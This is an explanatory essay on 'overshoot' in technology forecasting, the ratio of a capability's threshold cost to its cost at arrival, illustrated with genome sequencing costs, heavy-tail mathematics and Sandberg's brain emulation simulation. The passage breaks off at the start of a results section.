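# Overshoot in technological forecasting: how far a breakthrough can exceed the minimum cost needed to reach a capability threshold

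## What overshoot measures

Overshoot is how much cheaper a new capability is than it needs to be when it first works. Suppose a machine that can do a person's job becomes competitive with human workers at a million dollars a copy. If the first working version costs a billion dollars a copy, employers will keep hiring people and the machine will stay in the laboratory. If it costs one dollar a copy, a small firm can run thousands of copies within the week it first works. The capability and the date could be the same in both cases, so a forecast that gives only a date leaves out most of what an employer or a government would want to know.

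The ratio that separates the two cases is

overshoot = threshold cost ÷ cheapest cost at arrival

Overshoot is the threshold cost divided by the cost at arrival. The threshold cost is the cost at which the capability begins to matter, here a million dollars, and arrival is when the capability first works, at whatever price. The billion-dollar machine therefore has an overshoot of 0.001, and the one-dollar machine has an overshoot of 1,000,000. A technology with an overshoot above 1 arrives cheaper than it needs to be, while one below 1 is still too expensive. Because the values range so widely, they are easiest to compare in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) on a logarithmic scale, where every factor of ten takes up the same distance and break-even is at zero.

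| Overshoot | Orders of magnitude | Cheapest copy at arrival | What $1 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −3 | $1 billion | a thousandth of a copy |
| 1 | 0 | $1 million | one copy |
| 1,000 | +3 | $1,000 | 1,000 copies |
| 1,000,000 | +6 | $1 | a million copies |

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) expresses the same quantity, shown in the right-hand column, as the number of whole brain emulations a million dollars could run when the technology arrived. A whole brain emulation is a computer simulation detailed enough to reproduce what a particular brain does. The ratio uses the cost of the computing power for one emulation running in real time. The speed has to be fixed because an emulation at half speed needs half the hardware. For the same reason, a project with an overshoot of 1,000 can run a thousand emulations at human speed, or fewer and faster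 ones to the extent that the work of a brain can be divided among processors.

### Which cost counts

"Cost at arrival" can mean the cost of the first success or the cost of repeating it with the same methods, and for the human genome the two differ at least tenfold. NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, estimates that the first human genome sequence, finished in 2003, cost between $500 million and $1 billion, and that a second one made straight afterwards with the same methods would have cost about $50 million. NHGRI's *The 10-year anniversary of the Human Genome Project* (2013) gives $30 to 50 million and three to four months of work for the second genome, compared with six to eight years of active sequencing for the first. In October 2026, Ultima Genomics (2026), a maker of sequencing machines, announced supplies that bring the cost of a genome down to $60.

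These three figures are the costs of different things. The half billion or more paid for the first working version, including all the mapping and learning that went into it. The $50 million is what the cheapest version feasible with the methods of that date would have cost. The $60 is the lowest cost reached so far, and nobody knows the lowest that anyone will ever reach.

Overshoot is calculated from the $50 million that another genome would have cost in 2003, because no one then had the methods behind the $60 price. If the threshold is $1,000, a target researchers had already set, the overshoot in 2003 was 0.00002, meaning that a genome cost 50,000 times the threshold. Using the cost of the first version would make the shortfall another 10 to 20 times larger. Using the 2026 price would give an apparent overshoot of about 17, but that figure doesn't measure what was achievable in 2003.

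The 2003 estimate is for a highly accurate reference sequence, while later figures are for rougher drafts of one person's DNA. But judging by NHGRI's figures for 2006, about $14 million for a draft and $20 to 25 million for a finished sequence, this difference in quality seems to account for only a factor of about two in the nearly million-fold fall in cost.

For many technologies, the only recorded cost is that of the first working version. The cheapest feasible version would have cost no more than this, so the true overshoot was at least as large as the overshoot calculated from it.

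Development costs should be counted separately from the cost of each copy. The United States spent about $2.7 billion on the Human Genome Project, including work on model organisms, bioethics and new technology as well as the human sequence. Nobody has to spend that again to sequence another person. If development costs D and each copy costs c to make and run, then n copies cost D/n + c apiece. With D at $1 billion and c at $1,000, a single copy costs slightly more than $1 billion, while each of a million copies costs $2,000. Overshoot concerns c rather than D, although D determines who can afford to get there first.

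In AI, developing a system can cost far more than running it. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, separates three uses of computing: searching through possible designs, training a particular system, and running it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) People usually expect searching to take much more computing than training, and training much more than running. A developer who can pay for the search could then run a great many copies of the resulting system, so an extremely expensive project may well end in a high overshoot. Sandberg's model also covers only running costs. It includes the cost of computing for an emulation but not the cost of scanning the brain.

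### Choosing the threshold

When the capability is human work, the obvious threshold is the cost of hiring a human. Because wages are hourly and a buyer pays for a computer up front, comparing them requires estimating the value of the computer's work over its lifetime. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) assumes a worker who earns about $100 an hour and hardware that lasts about three years, or 24 × 365 × 3 = 26,280 hours. Hardware that matches the worker around the clock therefore does about $2.6 million worth of work before it wears out, which justifies paying about that much for it.

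Sandberg chose a round million as roughly the price at which an emulation becomes competitive with a person. The two figures differ by a factor of 2.6, or 0.4 orders of magnitude. Grace (2015), on AI Impacts' blog, starts from $50 an hour and also reaches around a million.

This figure depends heavily on the hardware running around the clock. At forty hours a week, the same hardware works 6,240 hours in three years and replaces only $624,000 in wages. Electricity and maintenance, which neither calculation includes, would lower the figure further. Still, such corrections usually change the threshold by a factor of a few, while possible overshoots range over many factors of ten.

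Some disagreements about the threshold are larger. Grace discusses the roboticist Hans Moravec, who held that human-like machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000. He reasoned that nobody would waste a computer worth tens of millions of dollars on work any person can do when it could be used on urgent problems in physics and mathematics. Grace objects that a $1,000 brain working forty hours a week for a few years costs about $0.16 an hour and could earn several hundred times that. The objection seems right, because a computer's market price already reflects what other users would pay for it, and a buyer who can earn more than the machine costs at that price has reason to buy it.

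Using Moravec's threshold instead of Grace's lowers every overshoot by three orders of magnitude, so a machine that is a thousand times cheaper than necessary by Grace's threshold is just affordable by Moravec's. It also delays the date at which hardware becomes affordable. The delay is 12 years if computing gets ten times cheaper every four years, as Grace assumed. It is 30 to 48 years at the slower recent pace given on AI Impacts' later page, a factor of ten every 10 to 16 years.

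Some thresholds have nothing to do with wages. Anderson, in *NIH offers $1000 genome grant*, describes how the US National Institutes of Health chose a price of $1,000 per genome and invited proposals for reaching it when a genome cost $10 million to $50 million. By 2013, when sequencing cost $4,000 to $5,000, NHGRI was comparing it to the cost of an MRI scan, so a hospital might have set the threshold several times higher than $1,000. For a government willing to pay $500 million for a reference sequence, the 2003 price of $50 million would have been ten times lower than necessary. Because the threshold depends on the buyer and the purpose, an overshoot figure means little unless both are known.

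The level of performance needs fixing too. In December 2024 ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gave results for o3, then a new model from OpenAI, on a set of coloured-grid puzzles that people could solve for about $5 each. With a very large amount of computing, o3 scored 87.5% at $4,560 a puzzle, an overshoot of about 0.001. With roughly 172 times less, it scored 75.7% at $26 a puzzle, an overshoot of about 0.2. Someone content with three puzzles in four would have called the model nearly affordable. (ARC Prize worked from the retail price of a related model, so OpenAI's own costs may have been different.)

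### Heavy tails

Nobody knows in advance what a technology will cost when it arrives, so a forecast of overshoot has to be a probability distribution. This distribution may have a heavy tail, which Nair, Wierman and Zwart explain in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails* as extreme values being more common than expected.

People's heights cluster around a typical value, without a heavy tail, and no adult is ten times as tall as another. City populations do have a heavy tail. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* points out that most US cities are small and a few are enormously larger than the rest. The average of a heavy-tailed distribution like this describes very little. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) notes that events many times larger than the mean are fairly common under a power law, which is one kind of heavy-tailed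 distribution.

In a made-up case, ten technologies arrive, nine with an overshoot of exactly 1 and the tenth with an overshoot of a billion. The mean overshoot is about 100 million, while the median, or middle value, is 1. Without the tenth technology, the mean would also be 1. Averaging the orders of magnitude (nine zeros and a nine) gives 0.9, which corresponds to an overshoot of about 8. The mean, the median and the averaged orders of magnitude are all correct summaries of the ten. The median is the better guide to what will probably happen, but someone adding up expected consequences may find that nearly the whole sum comes from one unlikely case. Sandberg's simulation has a somewhat similar shape, with much of its probability at modest overshoots and a tail that extends to astronomical ones.

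### Hardware overhang and discontinuity

Overshoot is easy to confuse with hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term for a situation in which, by the time someone has developed the software for powerful AI, enough computing hardware already exists to run many such systems. If the hardware's owners turn it over to AI, one system soon becomes many. If the software instead comes before the hardware is cheap, the first powerful AI is expensive and stays rare.

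Overshoot is a ratio of prices, whereas an overhang depends on how much hardware the world's data centres contain, so either can occur without the other. Suppose a copy needs $10 million worth of hardware and the threshold is $1 million. The overshoot is 0.1, so no employer would replace a worker with it. But if the world owns $1 trillion worth of suitable machines, it could run 100,000 copies, and a government with a strong enough reason might do so. If a copy instead needs only $1,000 worth of a specialised chip that factories have barely begun to make, the overshoot is 1,000, but for a year or two there are hardly any chips to run copies on.

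Writers on AI also use "overhang" in other ways. *taboo compute overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the writer's friends gave several meanings for "hardware overhang", most commonly that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post's best candidate for a standard meaning of "compute overhang" is that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs, and AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses a similar definition. Both definitions concern training, which is part of development cost, so they don't directly address what a finished copy costs to run.

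A discontinuity is a jump above a past trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a metric that had been gaining two units a year rises from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. The metric need not include price. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found, on weak evidence, no clear gain in explosive power per dollar.

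The number of years of progress an overshoot represents depends on how fast the price was already falling. If a service costs exactly the threshold price until a machine with an overshoot of 1,000 arrives, the machine cuts the price to a thousandth of that. This equals 12 years of progress if the price had been falling tenfold every four years, or about 227 years if it had been falling by 3% a year.

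AI Impacts excludes the step from nothing to the first example of a new thing from its count of jumps, because any such step is infinitely large compared with a history of zeros. Overshoot is a property of that first step. An argument on the AI Impacts page about AGI still connects overshoot to the jumps it counts. If a new technology started very high on a measure people cared about, a broader and older measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, should jump too. Such jumps are historically rare, so AI Impacts concludes that a technology is unlikely to start high on anything important.

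## Why overshoot can have a heavy tail

Very large overshoots can happen in three ways. Hardware can keep getting cheaper while researchers look for a missing idea. A random search for an affordable design can land far below the threshold. A cost that falls in uneven steps can cross the threshold on an unusually large step. Each process leads to a short formula, which depends on an assumption that may not hold.

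### Waiting for the last ingredient

A capability that needs both computing power and an idea arrives when the later of the two does. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) applied this to AI in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (a singularity here means a runaway improvement in machine intelligence). They started from a forecast, made in various forms by Moravec and other AI researchers, that computing power equal to a human brain's would become cheap within a few decades and that the software for human-level AI would probably follow within two more decades.

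Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about a talk Sandberg gave, considers how much hardware will be available when the first such AI works. If hardware is the last ingredient to appear (a hardware-limited arrival), someone builds the first system as soon as a research project can afford a big enough computer, and little computing power is left for further copies. If an idea is the last ingredient (a knowledge-limited arrival), sufficient hardware has already existed for some time and has been getting cheaper, so the first system is cheap enough to copy many times. The first system should therefore be cheaper if it arrives late than if it arrives early. Sandberg noted that this also applies to brain emulation, where the missing idea could come from neuroscience.

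He took a long wait seriously because AI research may have serial bottlenecks. The necessary inventions are rare, and experiments take time, with each depending on the results of the last. Ten thousand researchers probably can't do in one year what a thousand can do in ten. Between 1970 and 2010, hardware capacity grew a billionfold and the number of people in computer science grew twentyfold, but machine intelligence did not improve as radically.

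The blog post contains no formula, so what follows is a derivation from the argument. Let g be the factor by which price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys, grows each year. Let D be the delay in years between the date when hardware first suffices and the date of the missing discovery. If the overshoot would have been O₀ at the start of the delay, then

overshoot at arrival = O₀ × g^D

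If "suffices" means that the hardware for one copy costs exactly the threshold, O₀ is 1. With price-performance growing tenfold every five years, g is about 1.58. A five-year delay then gives an overshoot of 10, ten years gives 100, and thirty years gives a million. If "suffices" means only that a billion-dollar project could afford one copy, and the threshold is a million dollars, O₀ is 0.001, and the first 15 years of delay only bring the cost down to the threshold.

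Each extra year of delay multiplies the overshoot, so ordinary uncertainty about a date becomes enormous uncertainty about a cost. How heavy the tail is depends on the distribution of the delay. Suppose the chance of making the discovery is the same every year, however long the search has lasted. The delay then has an exponential distribution, in which the chance of waiting more than d years is e^(−rd) and the mean delay is 1/r. With O₀ at 1, the overshoot exceeds x only if the delay exceeds ln x / ln g years, so

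P(overshoot > x) = e^(−r ln x / ln g) = x^(−r / ln g)

Overshoot follows a power law with exponent r / ln g, where r is 1 divided by the mean delay in years and g is the annual growth factor. For tenfold growth every five years and a mean delay of ten years, r is 0.1, ln g is 0.46 and the exponent is about 0.22. The median delay is 6.9 years, which gives a median overshoot of 24, but there is a 5% chance of an overshoot above a million and a 1.1% chance of one above a billion.

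The mean overshoot in this example is infinite. Every further five years of searching multiplies the overshoot by ten but reduces the chance that the search is still going on only to 61% of its previous value. Each five-year stretch therefore adds about six times as much to the mean as the one before, and the sum grows without limit. The mean is finite only if the exponent is above 1, which requires a mean delay of less than 2.2 years. At the slower recent pace from AI Impacts, a factor of ten every 10 to 16 years, this cutoff rises to between 4.3 and 6.9 years, so a mean delay of ten years still gives an infinite mean.

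Every individual overshoot is finite, even if the distribution's mean is infinite. As *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains, any real set of measurements also has a finite average, but that average is occasionally huge, so one set's average is a poor guide to the next's. The typical largest value among n cases grows as n to the power of one over the exponent, here n^4.6. Among ten times as many technologies, the largest overshoot would typically be about 40,000 times larger.

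This route to a power law is well known in other fields. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) gives the general form, in which one quantity depends exponentially on another that has an exponential distribution. *Thresholded Power Law Size Distributions of Instabilities in Astrophysics* (2015) traces exponential growth that stops at a random time back to Willis and Yule, who applied it to the distribution of plants and animals in 1922. *On the Emergence of a Power Law in the Distribution of COVID-19* (2020) derives a power-law tail even when growth varies randomly from one period to the next and only the longest growth times follow an exponential distribution. These looser conditions matter for overshoot because hardware prices fall irregularly and a discovery may be nearly impossible in the first few years.

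The assumption that the yearly chance of discovery stays constant deserves more scrutiny. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* offers some evidence for it from mathematics. AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, updated the list in 2020, and estimated the fraction still unresolved at each age. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the data closely. But the sample includes only conjectures that people remember, perhaps because they were especially hard or because someone finally solved them. The relevance of this evidence to AI also depends on how closely the missing ideas resemble mathematical problems.

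A half-life of 117 years, combined with tenfold growth in hardware price-performance every five years, would give a median overshoot above 10²³. That figure is not credible, because over such a long wait the assumption of a constant growth rate would fail well before the discovery came.

Uncertainty about the rate of discovery makes the tail even heavier, because if a search has already failed for forty years, the discovery is probably difficult. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that the mean delay is ten years and a 10% chance that it is a hundred. The chance of an overshoot above a billion is then 7.4%, compared with 1.1% if the mean were known to be ten years. Most of that 7.4% comes from the hundred-year case.

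A different distribution of delays can thin the tail considerably. In his 2014 simulation, Sandberg used a normal distribution for the time neuroscience would need. Under a normal distribution, the yearly chance of discovery rises as the search goes on, so extremely long delays are very rare. Overshoot then has a lognormal tail, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed. The table compares exponential and normal delays, both with a mean and standard deviation of ten years, assuming tenfold growth every five years.

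| Overshoot above | Delay longer than | Chance, exponential delay | Chance, normal delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 years | 61% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 15 years | 22% | 31% |
| 1 million | 30 years | 5.0% | 2.3% |
| 1 billion | 45 years | 1.1% | 0.02% |
| 1 trillion | 60 years | 0.25% | 0.00003% |

(The normal distribution also gives a 16% chance of a negative delay. In those cases the idea comes before the hardware, and the overshoot is simply 1.)

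The choice of delay distribution matters a great deal for overshoots beyond a factor of a billion, but hardly at all up to about a thousand, where the normal delay even gives somewhat higher chances. With a normal delay, the mean overshoot is finite, but at about 4 million it is still far above the median of 100. Sandberg's standard deviation for neuroscience was 30 years rather than ten, which at this rate of growth corresponds to six orders of magnitude. With that standard deviation and a mean delay of ten years, the mean overshoot would be around 10⁴³, which is too large to be any more useful than an infinite mean.

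### Random search

Overshoot can also come from the discovery itself, even if hardware prices never change. Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, explained falling manufacturing costs as the result of random search within a fixed population of possible techniques. A factory tries techniques and keeps the cheapest one found so far, so its cost is the lowest of many random draws. Muth used this to explain why unit cost tends to fall as a power of the number of units already made. The theory also fits other features of the record, including slow early progress, irregular improvements and an eventual end to cost reduction.

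McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, work through the simplest case, in which each draw is equally likely to give any cost between 0 and 1. If the current cost is c, a new draw has a chance c of being cheaper, and a cheaper draw halves the cost on average. As the cost falls, successful draws become rarer, but their average proportional improvement stays the same. After t draws, the average cost is 1/(1 + t).

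In the more general case, the chance that a draw costs less than c falls as c^k when c is small. The exponent k indicates how scarce very cheap designs are, and after n draws the lowest cost falls as n^(−1/k). The distribution of overshoot follows from the same assumption. Suppose engineers estimate the cost of each design on paper and build the first one that comes in under the threshold T. Given that its cost is below T, the chance that it is also below T/x is (T/x)^k divided by T^k. T cancels, leaving

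P(overshoot > x) = x^(−k)

A lower threshold takes more draws to reach, but the distribution of overshoot is the same. Because the same k appears in both formulas, a technology whose cost falls quickly with effort can also overshoot the threshold by a large amount.

| k | Cost after twice as many draws | Median overshoot | Chance above 10 | Chance above 1,000 | Mean overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
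| 3 | 79% | 1.3 | 0.1% | 1 in a billion | 1.5 |
| 2 | 71% | 1.4 | 1% | 1 in a million | 2 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 4 | 32% | 3% | infinite |

As k falls from 2 to 0.5, the median overshoot rises only from 1.4 to 4, but the chance of an overshoot above 1,000 rises about 30,000-fold. The mean is infinite when k is 1 or less, which requires the cost to fall by at least half each time the number of draws doubles. According to McNerney and colleagues, the cost of a typical manufactured product falls much more slowly, to about 80% of its previous level with each doubling of cumulative production. If the number of draws is proportional to cumulative production, k is about 3 and overshoot exceeds 10 only once in a thousand cases. That assumption is uncertain because production is only a proxy for effort. Research spending, investment or time could be used instead, and each might imply a different k.

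Complexity also thins the tail. In McNerney and colleagues' model, a technology has many components, and changing one also changes the costs of several that depend on it. If a redesign draws new costs for d linked components, the chance that their total is below c falls, as c shrinks, in proportion to c raised to the power of d times the exponent for one component. Four linked components with an exponent of 0.5 each therefore behave like a single component with a k of 2, because all four costs must be low at once. Even a very lucky redesign may have little effect on the cost of the whole product, since eliminating the cost of parts that make up a tenth of the total saves only a tenth.

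The result that overshoot doesn't depend on the threshold is closely related to one in economics. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994) tries to explain why the number of researchers in American industry grew enormously while the number of patents stayed roughly flat and productivity kept rising. In the model, researchers draw ideas at random, and an idea earns a patent if it is better than every earlier idea for the same product. The nth idea for a product has a 1/n chance of being the best so far, whatever the distribution of quality, so each patent takes more and more research to produce.

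For productivity to grow steadily at a constant rate of patenting, the average patent must improve on the existing product by the same percentage, however good that product already is. Kortum proved that only Pareto distributions, in which the chance of exceeding a value falls as a power of that value, make the size of the improvement independent of the existing product. The ratio of the new quality to the old one then follows the same power law as the draws. Replacing the best existing product with a cost threshold gives the overshoot formula above.

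Kortum's evidence suggests that improvements are small. Econometric estimates put the parameter corresponding to 1/k below 0.1, so k would be above 10, and fewer than one patent in a thousand would double a product's quality. These estimates relate productivity growth to growth in accumulated research, so they describe ordinary research across whole industries. A particular field could have a much lower k without noticeably changing the average.

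Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, questions whether exponential growth in productivity requires a power law. New ideas are often combinations of old ones, and N ingredients can make 2^N recipes. If the number of ingredients that researchers have examined grows exponentially, the number of recipes grows so fast that even a thin-tailed distribution gives exponential growth. Each new idea is then a small improvement on what already exists.

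In Jones's example of a thin tail, the chance that an idea's productivity exceeds z is e^(−θz) for some constant θ. If an idea passes a threshold z, the chance that it also exceeds xz is e^(−θz(x−1)), so a given proportional overshoot becomes less likely as the threshold rises. If θz is 20, an idea that passes the threshold has a 14% chance of exceeding it by at least 10%, but only about one chance in 500 million of at least doubling it.

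Jones proposes a test based on the number of valuable ideas produced each year. Steady growth needs only a constant number if ideas follow Kortum's power law, but a rising number if they come from combinations with thin tails. Kortum worked from patent counts that were roughly flat up to about 1990, but over the longer period Jones examined, patents and academic publications rose sharply, both overall and within technology classes. This evidence suggests that improvements are usually small. Together with the slow learning curves of most products, it also suggests that random search seldom produces a large overshoot unless a field has an unusually good supply of cheap designs.

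In the models, each draw is random and ignores everything learned before, and McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) objects that Muth and his successors search a fixed population of possibilities and leave out the exchange between science and technology. Accounting for these factors could make large overshoots rarer or more common. Engineers who modify an existing design will mostly find others that cost nearly as much, so large leaps become rarer. But a scientific discovery may open up a new population of designs whose costs are largely unrelated to those of the old ones. Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) allows for something similar by letting the distribution shift when researchers benefit from earlier work.

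### Uneven steps

When a technology's overshoot at arrival is below 1, buyers care about the later moment when its cost first drops below the threshold. The "margin at crossing" is how far below the threshold the cost lands at that moment.

If costs fell smoothly, the overshoot would be zero. But McNerney and colleagues show how a technology's design can make progress uneven. In their simulations, a component that can change only along with many others rarely improves, so it eventually accounts for most of the cost. When a redesign succeeds, the total cost drops steeply, so over time cost falls in irregular steps. Designs with more evenly linked components improve more steadily.

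Renewal theory, the mathematics of events separated by random intervals, gives the average margin. Its best-known example is the bus passenger who turns up at a random time and is likelier to arrive during a long gap than a short one, because long gaps fill more of the day. In the same way, a distant threshold is likelier to lie within a large step than a small one, because large steps cover more of the distance. The chance that a step of a given size is the one that crosses is proportional to its frequency times its size. The threshold lies on average halfway along that step. If X is the size of a step in orders of magnitude and E stands for an average, then

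mean margin = E[X²] / (2 E[X])

The formula is standard, and applying it to technology costs is an extension. Suppose 90% of steps lower the cost by 0.1 orders of magnitude, or about a fifth, and 10% lower it by 2 orders, or a factor of 100. The average step is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.29 orders, and the average squared step is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.409. The mean margin is therefore 0.409 / (2 × 0.29), or about 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 5. Although only one step in ten is large, the step that crosses the threshold is large 69% of the time (0.2 / 0.29), and the cost lands more than a factor of ten below the threshold 34% of the time.

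If every step had instead been the average size of 0.29 orders of magnitude, the mean margin would have been about 0.15 orders, a factor of 1.4, and no margin could have exceeded a factor of 2. The average step is the same size in both cases, so a trend line fitted to past costs would not distinguish them.

Uneven steps alone don't produce a heavy tail. In this example, the margin can't exceed a factor of 100, the size of the largest step. The margin follows a power law if the step sizes, measured in orders of magnitude, have an exponential distribution with no upper limit. Measured the same way, the margin then has the same distribution as the steps, just as a search with a constant chance of success has the same expected time left after ten years as after one. If the average step is m orders of magnitude, the power law's exponent is 1/(2.3m). An average of 0.29 gives an exponent of 1.5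 and a mean margin of about a factor of 3, while an average above 0.43, or a factor of 2.7, gives an infinite mean.

Steps with still heavier tails can make the overshoot much larger. *Generalized Analysis of a Distributed Energy Efficient Algorithm for Change Detection* (Banerjee and Sharma, 2009) examines sensors that keep a running total and send a signal when it crosses a threshold. Totals built from power-law steps overshot the threshold by much more than totals built from bell-curve steps with the same mean and variance. They also crossed it sooner. At the highest threshold compared, the first crossing took an average of 1,880 steps with power-law steps and 19,020 with bell-curve steps. These totals drifted away from the threshold on average and could never fall below zero, so the numbers don't carry over to costs that tend to fall. But the results show that the mean and variance of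 past steps are not enough to predict an overshoot.

The renewal formula assumes that steps are independent of one another and of the threshold. A price target can break that assumption. Engineers working towards a $1,000 genome choose projects that could reach $1,000, and some may stop once they get there, so overshoot should be smaller than the formula implies. Overshoot also depends on what counts as one step. If a hundredfold improvement reaches the market in ten stages over five years, buyers see ten small steps, and the price may fall only slightly below the threshold at the stage that crosses it.

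### What could thin the tail

With the numbers used above, the average overshoot is 2 orders of magnitude from waiting, 0.9 from random search with k = 0.5, and 0.7 from uneven steps. The most extreme values therefore depend largely on long waits during which hardware keeps getting cheaper and the discovery gets no easier. There are several reasons to doubt that both conditions would hold at the same time for decades.

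Cheap hardware may itself speed up the missing discovery. In the exponential case, let the yearly rate of discovery increase as price-performance to the power b, starting from r. The chance of a large overshoot then becomes

P(overshoot > x) = exp[−(r / ln g) × (x^b − 1) / b]

This falls faster than any power of x, so the mean is finite for every b above zero. Even a weak link makes large overshoots much less likely. With b = 0.1, hardware that is ten times cheaper raises the rate of discovery by only 26%. But in the example with a mean delay of ten years, the chance of an overshoot above a million drops from 5% to 0.15%, and the chance of one above a billion from 1.1% to about 3 in 10 million. With b = 0.5, the chance of an overshoot above 100 drops from 37% to 2%.

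*Why early singularities are softer* described the link as pretty weak in many areas of AI but not absent. Better hardware brought large improvements in chess, text processing and computer vision, and allowed researchers to use larger datasets. Later estimates don't settle how strong the link is. A forum comment, *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, estimates that AI algorithms have recently improved three- to fourfold a year, while research labour grew 1.6-fold and hardware fourfold. Because labour and hardware grew together, we can't tell from the trend which was responsible. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the argument that better algorithms require experiments that use a lot of computing power, and finds a good chance that a fixed supply of hardware would not slow AI-run research until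 a late stage.

The objection still looks strong for AI, because researchers test their ideas on the same kind of hardware that later runs the finished system, and only a small b is needed. It is weaker for brain emulation, where much of the missing knowledge would have to come from laboratory neuroscience. Other ingredients of brain emulation may also depend on each other. Sandberg suggested that good scanning methods would probably speed up neuroscience, and vice versa, but his simulation left this out. A forecaster who sees a 20% chance that cheap hardware gives no help should still keep a fifth of the original tail, or about a 0.2% chance of an overshoot above a billion.

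Buyers may also pay for an early version that is slow or wasteful. Sandberg pointed out that a project could have an emulation sooner if it accepted a slowed-down one. If hardware is the last requirement to be met and improves tenfold every five years, an emulation at a hundredth of human speed arrives ten years earlier. A full-speed copy would cost a hundred times more at that date than ten years later, and the overshoot is a hundred times smaller.

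If knowledge is the last thing missing, running slowly doesn't help, but extra computing may make up for the missing idea. Suppose an undiscovered efficient method would cost $1 million a copy today, which is exactly the threshold. A known brute-force method needs a million times as much computing, which would cost $1 trillion. If the price of computing falls tenfold every five years, the brute-force version costs $1 billion after 15 years, and a wealthy project builds it. The capability then arrives with an overshoot of 0.001. This rules out an overshoot above 1,000, which would have required more than 15 years to pass without any working version before the efficient method was found.

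The sudden fall in cost may still come later. If someone discovers the efficient method in year 30, when a brute-force copy costs $1 million and an efficient one costs $1, the price drops by a factor of a million. This is a discontinuity in an existing technology rather than an overshoot at arrival, but the effect on an employer could be much the same.

Physical limits eventually end the growth of price-performance. Some are very distant, such as the 10⁴⁰ operations per second that Sandberg quotes as a theoretical limit for a one-kilogram computer. The energy needed to erase information sets a closer limit. By Landauer's principle, a computer at room temperature must use at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each bit it erases. A machine that erases 10¹⁸ bits a second, for example, needs at least 3 milliwatts, which costs about three-quarters of a cent over three years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.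 Against a threshold of $1 million, its overshoot could therefore not exceed a factor of about 130 million. Cheaper electricity would raise this limit, as would reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits. Extreme cooling would help less because the cooling itself takes energy.

Any limit makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends almost entirely on where the limit is. In the example with an exponent of 0.22, if price-performance stops growing after 40 years, overshoot cannot exceed 100 million and the mean is about 2.3 million. If growth lasts 60 years, the maximum is a trillion and the mean is about 3.2 billion. The median is 24 in both cases.

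## A simulation of brain emulation and its extreme tail

Whole brain emulation needs a great deal of both computing and science, and nobody knows which will be ready first. Sandberg's 2014 model uses a Monte Carlo simulation to turn this uncertainty into a distribution of overshoots. The simulation draws a random value for each unknown quantity, then calculates when an emulation would arrive and what it would cost. It repeats this 100,000 times, and each repetition is one scenario. The main results below come from version 1.2 of the paper, which uses different hardware data from the earlier versions.

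### How the model works

In the simulation, an emulation arrives once computers are powerful enough, a project has the money to buy them, scanners can record a whole human brain, and neuroscientists know how to turn the scan into a running model.

The computing power needed to emulate a human brain depends on how much of the brain's detail the emulation must reproduce. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, distinguished 11 levels of detail. For most of them, they estimated the computing power required in FLOPS, or arithmetic operations per second.

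| Level | What the emulation tracks | FLOPS for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | The firing of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | The electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10²² |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ |

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most of the experts expected brain emulation to require a level between 4 and 6, though two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. The simulation therefore draws the required level from a bell curve centred near level 5, with a spread of about one level.

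It then draws a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. The draw is uniform on a logarithmic scale, so a budget is as likely to fall between $1 million and $10 million as between $100 million and $1 billion.

Sandberg projected the price of computing from historical data that Koh and Magee published in 2006. Each scenario draws a random sample of points from the data, with repeats allowed and as many points as the original, and fits an S-shaped curve to them. The curve levels off because physical limits must eventually stop the improvement. The samples differ slightly between scenarios, so the projections differ too. Hardware is ready in the year when the budget first buys enough computing to run one emulation in real time.

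In the simulation, serious research on scanning starts at a random date within 30 years. A working scanner then takes about ten years, roughly as long as the Human Genome Project, with a standard deviation of ten years. Sandberg found neuroscience the hardest part to estimate and gave its delay, counted from the same starting date, a standard deviation of 30 years. The emulation arrives when the last of the hardware, scanning and neuroscience is ready.

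As an invented example, suppose the simulation draws level 5 and a budget of $100 million. Level 5 takes 10²² FLOPS, or about 10¹⁶ MIPS (millions of instructions per second, the unit of the hardware data). AI Impacts considers a million FLOPS and one MIPS close enough for estimates of this kind, though the units differ. Hardware is ready when a dollar buys 10⁸ MIPS, say in 2045. If scanning is ready in 2042 and neuroscience in 2070, the emulation arrives in 2070. By then a dollar might buy 10¹² MIPS, so a copy costs $10,000 and the overshoot is 100. If neuroscience had been ready in 2040, the emulation would have arrived in 2045 and cost $100 million, an overshoot of 0.01.

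### Arrival dates and overshoots

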